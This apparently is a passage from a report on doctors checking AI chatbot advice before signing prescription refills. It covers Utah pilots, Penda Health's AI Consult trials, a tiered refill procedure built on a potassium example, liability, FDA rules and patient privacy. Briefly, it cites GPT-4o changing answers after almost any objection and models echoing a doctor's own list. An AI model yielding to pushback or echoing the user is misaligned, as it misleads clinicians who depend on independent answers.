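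HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that two drugs were removed and mentions no move to the second phase. The independent evaluators don't appear to have published any results. The original agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, so the state has probably extended the agreement, but a public announcement is hard to find.

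Utah announced another refill pilot in October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a service from August AI for stable adults on long-term drugs, excluding controlled substances. At first, prescribers will review each refill before it reaches the patient. In later phases, they will review it only afterwards. HealthDay reports that the company needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. August AI also compares each request with Surescripts data, which has the same gaps.

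## Ways of verifying an answer before signing

Doctronic's reviewing physicians can miss whatever its AI failed to find out, and a doctor who checks a chatbot's answer can have the same problem. It helps to use an independent check, one whose result does not depend on the answer being checked or on the same incomplete information.

A check can pass one part of that definition and fail the other. Suppose the doctor in the potassium case copies the question into a second chatbot. Its reply doesn't depend on the first chatbot's answer, because the doctor pasted in only the question. But the question contains the same two drug names, two doses, diagnosis and age, and still lacks the date of the last potassium test. Opening the laboratory results passes both parts, because they include the date and don't depend on what either chatbot wrote.

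### What each check can catch

An answer about a refill may contain a false statement, such as a wrong dose. It may omit a step that every patient on the drug needs, such as regular potassium tests. It may also omit something overdue for this particular patient. The table compares how well nine common checks catch these three kinds of error. Its entries are judgements based on what each check covers, not measured rates.

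| Check | False statement | Standard step left out | Test overdue for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the answer | Only an obvious slip | Rarely | No |
| The doctor's own knowledge | Yes, on familiar ground | If the doctor thinks of it | No |
| Asking the same chatbot again | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the question changes | No |
| Opening the citations | Yes | No | No |
| Asking a second model | Often | Sometimes | Only if it can read the record |
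| Drug reference | Yes | Yes, if the doctor reads the monitoring advice | No |
| Laboratory results | Only a claim about the results | No | Yes, if the doctor knows what to look for |
| Rule-based alert | Some wrong doses and interactions | If somebody has written a rule for it | If the rule tracks test dates |
| Pharmacist | Yes | Often | Usually not, without access to results |

Rereading an answer can catch the wrong drug or the wrong unit, but it adds no information. The doctor's own knowledge adds information, but it is fully independent of the answer only if the doctor uses it before reading. A doctor who has already read a confident paragraph about doses and dizziness will tend to think about those topics.

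How much a doctor gains by asking the same chatbot again depends on why it left something out. Suppose it omits potassium from 20% of its answers. If the omissions are random and the doctor asks twice, the chance that both answers omit it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the chatbot omits potassium because the doctor asked only about doses, both answers will lack it and the figure stays at 20%. Asking a different question therefore helps more than repeating the first. "Are you sure?" is a poor choice because some models change their answers after almost any objection, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Lopez and colleagues.

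The library at UMass Chan Medical School advises OpenEvidence users to verify answers whenever possible, and points to the tool's citations as a quick way to trace the evidence. This works well for catching false statements. A doctor can open the source cited for a spironolactone dose and see whether it gives 25 mg. But citations can't show what the chatbot left out, because a missing sentence has no citation. A doctor who reads on to the warnings in the same document may well find the one about potassium, but by then the doctor is using the document as a drug reference rather than checking a citation.

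A drug reference's entry for spironolactone lists potassium testing whether or not the doctor asks about it, but contains nothing about the patient. The laboratory results show that the last test was 14 months ago, but they won't alert a doctor who isn't thinking about potassium. The doctor therefore needs to check both. Having access to a reference isn't enough, because the students tested by Lyell and colleagues had one and still missed most of the errors when the alerts were wrong.

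A rule-based alert can combine the reference and the record. Once someone writes a rule for "lisinopril with spironolactone, last potassium test more than six months ago", the software can apply it to every refill without anyone having to remember it. Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic chain behind AI Consult, tried simple rules before it adopted an LLM, building reminders for some common conditions into its records software in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. Other quality work was under way at the same time, so the rise can't all be attributed to the rules.

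Korom and colleagues considered those rules too narrow for the variety of patients Penda sees. This matters less for refills, because each drug needs only a few checks, all known in advance. A rule still fails if the drug list is incomplete, and a check for overdue tests will search the wrong records if a hospital holds the result.

A pharmacist checks the prescription independently and may well notice that a patient taking both drugs needs a potassium test, but usually has to phone the practice to find out when the last one was done. A pharmacist who works in the practice and has access to its records could look up the date.

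### How doctors check answers now

For *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) asked 22 generalist physicians in the United States to work through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4, then interviewed them. The physicians used their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the chatbot's output were relevant, an approach the researchers call "physician as filter". Their trust in the output depended on what they already knew, and they were more wary when it gave no references.

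Filtering a chatbot's suggestions can remove wrong or irrelevant ones, but it can't add missing ones. If the doctor also uses the chatbot to widen the list of possibilities, as these physicians thought it could, the two together may cover more than either alone. A one-line question about a dose, though, leaves little to filter. The physicians had a median of only three years' experience, and the interviews recorded how they described their checking but didn't measure how many errors it caught.

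Experienced doctors aren't necessarily better at judging a chatbot's answers. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, notes that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. Reluctance to use an algorithm's advice appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. An experienced doctor might therefore dismiss a correct reminder about potassium because the patient has taken both tablets for years.

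NBC News asked doctors how often they clicked on OpenEvidence's links to sources, and most said they did so only when they got an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo. The finding is informal, and "most" may mean a dozen doctors or fewer, because the more than two dozen people NBC interviewed included administrators and students, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*.

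Doctors may commonly check only the answers that surprise them. This is a sensible way to save time when the concern is a false statement, because an answer that contradicts what the doctor knows deserves a closer look. But in the potassium case, the doctor expected to hear that the doses were usual, and the chatbot confirmed it. The omission caused no surprise, so the doctor had no reason to check further.

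### Warning signals and second models

Attaching a warning to an answer is one way to make a doctor check it more carefully. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI, who worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

Half the trial, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw two things:

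- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT is on medical benchmarks, meant to set realistic expectations;
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light.

Three models from different families produced the rating, and the software averaged their scores. The planned models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which was from the same family as the model being judged.

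Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the interval includes a very small one. These physicians saw both the traffic light and the general statement about accuracy, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Qazi and colleagues posted the preprint on 2 June 2026, and the Lahore University of Management Sciences funded the work.

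The planted errors gave the three judging models something to detect. If they rated "Yes, both are usual daily doses", all three might reasonably score it highly, and the doctor would see a green light next to an answer that left out the potassium check. The green light could then do harm by making the doctor feel that somebody had already checked. For refills, the judging models would need to rate completeness as well as accuracy.

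Wu and colleagues came closer to addressing this question because their NOHARM benchmark counts omissions. They arranged models in three ways. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a chain, a second model revised the first model's answer. In an ensemble, several models answered separately and another combined their work.

With the same final reviewer and number of models, review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points. Teams that combined models from different companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did better than a single company's model reviewing itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, so the reviewer can catch some that the first model missed.

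The choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference than the mix of models. Some teams of models did no better than the best model alone, and a poorly arranged team could do worse. A doctor with access to two chatbots should therefore have the stronger one review the answer last, if it's clear which one that is.

Every model in these teams received the full case and all the earlier answers, so reviewers could easily build on earlier work but had no patient information that the first model lacked. A second model reviewing an answer to a one-line question has much less information than NOHARM's reviewers did. It may well give a useful reminder to check potassium, but it can't report that the last test was 14 months ago.

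A model that can read the patient's record could provide a more independent check. But the model that Normand and colleagues tested on NHS records was much better at detecting that a patient had a problem than at getting the details right, so a doctor should treat such a model's output as a reason to open the record rather than as a final answer.

### A background checker in Nairobi

Each time a clinician finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications, Penda's AI Consult automatically sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. In under three seconds on average, it returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

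In the study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the software made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that this meant one fewer error for every 14 visits, which implies error rates of about 49% with the software and 57% without it. A panel of 108 physicians judged a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the software. The 57% rate is strikingly high, and two physicians who read the same notes agreed only modestly on whether they contained an error. This inconsistency affects both groups, so it casts more doubt on the rates than on the difference between them.

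A green tick was weak evidence that all was well, as the panel's findings show when sorted by the software's final colour:

| Final colour | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were related to the physicians' judgement of treatment, although a third of the visits with a green tick still had a treatment error. For tests, the colour made no detectable difference, so a clinician at Penda could not have relied on a green tick to rule out a missing test, such as an overdue potassium test.

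The alerts also took a good deal of human effort to work. In the first month, clinicians often acknowledged a red alert and changed nothing, and treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left an alert unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the software, for whom the alerts ran unseen in the background.

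The study did not test refills. It left out patients in Penda's long-term blood pressure programme, and the patients' median age was about 21. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the software said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

OpenAI, whose model the software used, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who judged the notes. The physicians didn't know the study's purpose, which is a safeguard, but an outside group with no product to promote would be more convincing.

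The later randomised trial of the software comes closer to that. According to the University of Birmingham, the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. Its authors include Penda staff, but none lists an affiliation with OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the software and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

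Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures with the software, which was not statistically significant. The raw counts, which have been reported less widely, show slightly more failures with the software, 102 against 94. Neither figure shows a benefit or rules one out. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

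Expert reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This time nobody offered incentives or enforced the alerts, which may explain why so much good advice went unused.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told NPR that the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. A yellow alert about a baby's heart rate once led her to listen to the chest and find a probable heart defect that she says she would have missed. A background checker can catch this kind of omission because the heart rate was already in the notes. To catch an old potassium result, it would need that result in the notes too.

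OpenAI still cites the first study. Its *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), published in August, nearly six weeks after the trial came out, repeated the 13% reduction without mentioning the trial. Hicks works for OpenAI and co-wrote the first study.

### A refill procedure

The following procedure combines evidence on prescribing, automation bias and chatbots. No trial has tested it as a whole, so the number of omissions it would prevent is unknown.

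1. List the checks before asking the chatbot. The best list is one that the practice has already written for that drug, with an interval for each test.
2. Open the record. Look for the date and value of each test on the list, the current dose, the other drugs and the reason for the prescription.
3. Ask what is missing. Ask the patient about recent illness, missed tablets and anything bought without a prescription. Then ask the chatbot what a prescriber should check before this renewal and what it would need to know about the patient.
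4. Confirm the dose in a drug reference, and compare it with the latest dose in the record.
5. If a check is overdue, order it and give a short supply, or hold the refill if even a few more doses could be dangerous.
6. Record what was done, including the date and value of each result.

The doctor writes the list before reading the chatbot's answer because a doctor who reads that answer first may not consider anything beyond it. The doctor also should not give the list to the chatbot, because a model that has the doctor's answers tends to repeat them, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The doctor can then compare the list with the chatbot's suggestions and learn from the differences.

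With a written list of checks, the doctor doesn't have to think of the right check at the right moment, which is the weakest point in any review. But whoever writes the list may leave something out, and then every refill of that drug will have the same gap. The practice should build the list from current guidance and the drug's label, not by asking the chatbot whose answers it is supposed to check.

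Doctors need to open the results themselves even when the chatbot appears inside the record. Mount Sinai's agreement with OpenEvidence puts a link in the patient's record but gives the company no access to the hospital's patient data, The New York Times reported. A doctor who clicks the link might easily assume that the tool has read the record.

In the third step, the wording of the question should suit the product, because in tests by Wu and colleagues, asking for a complete plan helped only the general-purpose models. With a clinical evidence tool, a plain question such as "What should I check before renewing lisinopril and spironolactone together?" is probably enough. Either way, the chatbot's reply can add items to the list but shouldn't remove any.

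Holding the refill makes more sense than giving a short supply when there are already signs of trouble, such as a recent high potassium result that nobody acted on, or several days of vomiting in a patient on both tablets. The doctor then needs to arrange care the same day, because without follow-up the patient has only been refused the medicine.

The last step requires dates and values because a tick or a code gives so little information. In the NHS records that Normand and colleagues studied, patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of medication reviews coded as having found a problem and 30.2% of those coded as having found none. The next prescriber can check an entry such as "Potassium 4.6 on 3 March, next due in September", but not "medication review done".

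### The procedure on the potassium case

The practice's list of checks for lisinopril with spironolactone consists of potassium and kidney function every six months, blood pressure, other drugs that raise potassium, and the reason for prescribing spironolactone.

The doctor opens the record and sees that the last potassium result, from 14 months ago, was 4.6 mmol/L. The result is normal but the test is overdue, which settles the main question before the doctor uses a chatbot. The record also shows that the spironolactone is for high blood pressure, so there is no heart failure clinic that might have done a more recent test.

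Next the doctor asks what the patient takes for the knee. Suppose the patient has taken ibuprofen most days for the past month. No record would have shown this, and it makes the blood test more urgent. The doctor suggests a different painkiller, then asks the chatbot what else to check. Its answer includes potassium, kidney function and ibuprofen, which the doctor has already considered, and salt substitutes, which often contain potassium. If the patient has been using one, the chatbot has caught something that the doctor and the list both missed.

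A drug reference confirms that both doses are usual, and the record shows nobody has changed them. The doctor orders a potassium and kidney test for the next morning, prescribes seven days of each drug and asks a named colleague to look at the result if the doctor is away. The note lists the ibuprofen, the salt substitute, the date of the old result and the length of the supply.

If the new result is 4.7, the doctor can prescribe a longer supply and book the next test in six months. If it is 5.8, the practice phones the patient that day and reviews both drugs. If the patient never goes for the test, the short supply runs out within a week, and the doctor has to reconsider the refill much sooner than with a year's prescription.

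### Whether there is time

The obvious objection is that no doctor can do all this for every refill. Visits at Penda lasted a median of 11 minutes, and Njeri said her team may see five or six patients an hour. The potassium case might take about four minutes:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Read the list for the two drugs | 15 |
| Open the results, doses and drug list | 45 |
| Question the patient | 45 |
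| Ask the chatbot and read the reply | 45 |
| Confirm the doses in a reference | 30 |
| Order the test and a short supply | 45 |
| Write the note | 15 |
| Total | 240 |

These times are assumptions, and a practice should replace them with its own. The full procedure's four minutes would take up more than a third of an 11-minute visit booked for a knee problem. At 20 refills a day, it would take 80 minutes, so the objection is correct if every refill gets the full procedure.

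But most refills don't need it. A practice can sort them into tiers by how much harm an overdue check could do and how quickly, with the tests for each drug as a starting point. The daily numbers here are invented too:

| Tier | Examples | What the doctor does | Minutes each | Refills a day | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Steroid nasal spray for hay fever | Confirm the need and dose, and ask what has changed | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
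| Middle | Metformin, levothyroxine, lisinopril alone | The same, and compare test dates with the list | 1.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| High | Lisinopril with spironolactone, lithium, warfarin, methotrexate, apixaban | All six steps | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The total is 27.5 minutes instead of 80. A doctor who already spends half a minute on each refill would need an extra 17.5 minutes a day. For someone with a full clinic, that may still mean fewer appointments or a later evening.

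The tier has to reflect the whole prescription and the patient. Lisinopril alone is in the middle tier but moves up when the patient also takes spironolactone, because the two together can raise potassium too far. A doctor who sorts each drug separately would put that combination in too low a tier. Poor kidney function would move metformin up as well.

Much of the checking can be done without the doctor and without making the patient wait. A nurse or pharmacist can compare test dates with the list the day before, and software can display them beside the request, as the Mayo Clinic's panel did. The Mayo clinicians still approved most requests that had something out of date, so saving time won't be enough unless the practice also agrees on what to do when a test is overdue. A standing rule that such patients get a blood test and a short supply would save the doctor from having to decide each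 time.

A doctor who has only a minute should check the laboratory results and ask about painkillers instead of consulting the chatbot. In the potassium case, the doctor would find both the overdue test and the ibuprofen this way. The doctor can look up the dose in a drug reference later.

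## Who is responsible for advice that nobody checked

Suppose the doctor in the potassium case never orders the blood test. Two months after the renewal, the patient collapses with a disturbed heart rhythm, and the hospital finds a potassium level of 7.1 mmol/L. The chatbot was right about the doses, and the doctor signed the prescription. The question of who is responsible has at least three meanings:

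| Kind of responsibility | Who enforces it | Needs harm to a patient? | The question in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's professional duty | A licensing board or medical regulator | No | Would a competent doctor have signed without a recent result? |
| Legal liability | A civil court | Yes | Did somebody's carelessness cause the collapse, and who should pay? |
| The maker's duty | Device regulators, and courts in claims about faulty products | Only in court | Was the product safe for the use the company sold it for? |

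If the potassium had stayed normal, the patient would have no injury to sue over. But the doctor would have taken the same risk, and a regulator could still object to it.

Even when a patient has been injured, a claim is hard to prove if the test was never done. The patient normally has to show that a test at the time would probably have led to different treatment, and nobody knows what the result would have been. For example, if the patient started taking ibuprofen a week after the visit, a test at the visit might have been normal.

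Whoever signs a prescription is usually considered responsible for it. In Western Independent's *Chat GP*, Mark Duncan-Smith, a former president of the Australian Medical Association in Western Australia, applies the same principle to AI. He says accountability is the first requirement of Australia's health regulator, AHPRA, and that a professional who uses AI remains responsible for its output.

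It is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible for acting on unchecked advice, because the doctor holds the licence, can open the laboratory results and can refuse to sign. The decision is still the doctor's after asking a chatbot, just as it is after informally asking a colleague.

In the Nuffield Trust's survey of UK family doctors, large majorities of both those who used AI and those who didn't worried that practices adopting it could face professional liability problems. Slashdot's *30% of Doctors In UK Use AI Tools In Patient Consultations*, which reproduces a Guardian report, says a lack of regulation has left doctors unsure which tools are safe.

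### When the employer allows no time to check

The usual position is harder to defend when the employer supplies the chatbot and sets the pace. A clinic might tell its doctors to use a chatbot for renewals and give them ten minutes a day for 20 requests, or 30 seconds each. Even the tiered refill procedure would take nearly three times as long. In 30 seconds, a doctor might read the chatbot's reply about lisinopril and spironolactone and sign the renewal without checking it.

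The doctor could still have prescribed a seven-day supply, which takes little longer than prescribing a year's supply, and could have told the clinic that the schedule was unsafe. If lack of time were a complete excuse, patients would have the least protection in the busiest clinics.

But blaming only the doctor would not fix the cause, because the next doctor would have the same 30 seconds. The clinic chose the tool and the schedule, and it gains from the speed. Courts can take some account of this, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a patient may also be able to claim that the clinic organised care carelessly. A licensing board could still ask the doctor why they signed.

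The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party controlled. The doctor is responsible for signing without checking the advice, but the clinic shares the responsibility if it made a proper check impossible. The clinic's share should be larger if doctors had warned it that they couldn't check properly.

US provider groups have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these products, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

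That argument is strong for one part of the potassium case. A company can test more thoroughly than any clinic could whether its chatbot mentions potassium whenever a doctor names both drugs. But the doctor still has to find the date of this patient's last potassium test, unless the product reads the patient's record.

### US rules for software that advises doctors

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA sorts software for clinical decisions into "non-device" products, which are exempt, and "device" products, which it regulates. An exempt product must meet all four conditions set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

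1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

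A potassium result in the health record counts as medical information, so a chatbot could read it and still meet the first condition. The fourth condition raises harder questions.

The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, made a minor correction to a 6 January revision that the FDA issued without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size. The guidance sets out the FDA's interpretation and is not binding, so a company may meet the fourth condition in another way.

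The FDA does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A routine refill isn't urgent in that sense. In the hard case, the clinic's schedule leaves too little time, but the FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the professional will have enough. A product could therefore meet the condition as designed, even when used in a clinic where nobody has time to review its reasoning.

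### Whether a doctor can review an omission

The FDA clearly recognises the danger, since its description of automation bias includes "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so", which fits the potassium case almost exactly. But the fourth condition concerns the basis for the recommendations that the software presents. The chatbot presented one claim, that both doses were usual, and a link to the drug labels would let the doctor check it. It presented nothing about blood tests, so on a narrow reading the condition does not require it to provide a basis for any advice about them.

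Other parts of the guidance support a broader reading. The FDA recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure reports whether the record lacked any information it expected. In another, software that ranks treatments for depression doesn't meet the condition, partly because it omits the warnings and contraindications on the drugs' labels. By the same reasoning, a product that advises on renewing spironolactone should show the potassium warning and state that it has no recent potassium result.

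The broader reading fits the condition's purpose better, but it works only for gaps that somebody expected. The kidney software has a fixed list of inputs and can report when one is missing. A chatbot accepts any question and has no such list unless its developer writes one. A product could therefore meet the condition for a predictable gap, such as an overdue potassium test, but not for every gap a doctor might care about.

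Simpler software can more easily qualify for an exemption from device regulation. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, and one that reminds the doctor to order a diabetes test based on the date of the patient's last one. Both must still meet the fourth condition. A reminder about an overdue potassium test looks very similar, so device regulation is unlikely to stop a clinic from installing one.

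General-purpose chatbots fit the scheme badly. They answer both doctors and patients, while the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA also regulates products largely by their intended use, and a chatbot has an enormous number of uses. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr et al., 2026) quotes a *JAMA* report's conclusion that AI tools capable of so many tasks seriously challenge this approach. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

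Regulating chatbots as medical devices wouldn't guarantee that they help patients. According to the same *JAMA* report, a product doesn't necessarily have to improve patients' outcomes to get FDA clearance.

### Rules the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It outlines a way to rate these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The range runs from giving information, such as a risk score, to prescribing a drug without a human, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is also considering an evaluation modelled on how hospitals and boards assess doctors' credentials.

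The paper creates no new requirements. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments were due by 19 October, and patients, providers and companies sent hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

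This kind of rating could place the potassium case too low, because the chatbot only gave information, and it was correct. The harm came from a decision that the answer made easier.

The FDA's thinking about users has a similar weakness. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes the agency's view that a professional may be better placed than a patient to recognise a questionable response. That is reasonable when the response gives a wrong dose, but not when it leaves something out.

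The agency also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a product for patients any less directive. Regulators could ask the same about notices that tell doctors to use their own judgement. A doctor who reads such a notice still needs the date of the last test and the time to look for it.

### A doctor who read ChatGPT's answer aloud

Maddy Forbes, a 24-year-old patient in Western Australia, told Western Independent that she watched her doctor copy her blood test results, age and date of birth into ChatGPT. The doctor read her the reply word for word as it appeared. The advice was to take a higher dose of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. When Forbes asked whether the advice was legitimate, the doctor minimised the window and said it was what she recommended.

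Another doctor later looked at the same blood test and told Forbes that she didn't need a higher dose. Two doctors can disagree about a thyroid result, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT was wrong. The more serious problem is that the first doctor, by Forbes's account, took no time to consider ChatGPT's reply. Under the usual position, that doctor became responsible for the recommendation once she adopted it as her own.

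Forbes complained to the clinic. She says the practice manager told her it was "not that big of a deal". The clinic then confirmed by email that the doctor had used ChatGPT "to assist in summarising medical information". It also claimed that the doctor had entered no identifiable data and had obtained verbal consent.

Forbes disputes the consent, and the email states in one sentence that the doctor obtained it and in another that she "believed she had" it. The word "summarising" also doesn't match Forbes's account of a recommendation to change a dose. A date of birth can help identify someone, especially alongside an age and test results.

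Forbes took her complaint to AHPRA, which replied six months later that it would take no further action. Western Independent gives no reasons for that decision, so the outcome doesn't show that the regulator approved of what the doctor did. The clinic's email is the only source for the doctor's side. Forbes left the practice after more than five years as a patient.

### Patient data and the "HIPAA compliant" label

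HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and certain other organisations to protect identifiable health information. Some chatbots that hospitals haven't approved advertise HIPAA compliance, and doctors told Ruprecht that this had led some colleagues to believe they could safely upload patients' information.

Iliana Peters, a lawyer who used to lead HIPAA enforcement for the federal government, told Ruprecht that the belief is mistaken. She thinks no company should use the term "HIPAA compliance", because only government regulators should apply it.

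The label also doesn't cover the hospital's side of the arrangement. Before a company handles identifiable patient data for a hospital, the two normally need a written contract governing how the company uses and protects that data. A doctor who signs up with a personal email address doesn't create that contract, however good the company's security is.

For most refill questions, the doctor can avoid identifying the patient. "What should I check before renewing lisinopril and spironolactone for someone in their early seventies?" identifies nobody. If the potassium result matters, the doctor can write "potassium 4.6, tested 14 months ago" and leave out the calendar date. So, at least for a refill, protecting privacy doesn't have to mean withholding facts the model needs. A long and unusual history is much harder to disguise.

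### Whether to tell the patient

Duncan-Smith believes doctors must tell patients when they use AI in a consultation. He thinks entering patient-specific information is inappropriate at this stage, but de-identified information may be acceptable. He notes that Australia has guidelines but no specific laws on generative AI in doctors' offices.

One objection is that doctors don't announce every textbook or website they consult. If a doctor looks up a usual dose and types nothing about the patient, a formal request for consent would add little. But Forbes's information left the practice, and the chatbot's reply became her treatment advice. Either is a good enough reason to tell the patient first.

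Consent also has to be specific. A patient who agrees to software that writes up the visit hasn't agreed to a chatbot that recommends a dose. Forbes accepts AI for transcribing notes but objects to a doctor pasting her blood results into a chatbot.

Telling the patient about the AI program might also help fill in missing information. A doctor could say, "I'm checking this with an AI program, and I've only typed in these two tablets." The patient may then mention that they also take ibuprofen.

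### What the makers' terms settle

According to Ruprecht, OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its services for "tailored advice" without consulting a licensed health professional. That is a clear instruction for a patient at home, but a doctor who asks about a renewal is already a licensed professional, so the rule doesn't require a second person or any extra check.

Terms of use are mainly an agreement between the company and the user. When the user is a doctor, the patient usually hasn't agreed to them, so they are a poor guide to what the patient could claim. With Doctronic, the user is the patient, which is why Utah's objection to the company's malpractice disclaimer mattered.

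A hospital or clinic has more bargaining power than an individual doctor. Before buying a chatbot for renewals, it could require the developer to test whether the chatbot leaves out monitoring advice, and to repeat those tests whenever the underlying model changes. It could also ask for the results drug by drug, because a good average could hide a poor result for lisinopril with spironolactone.
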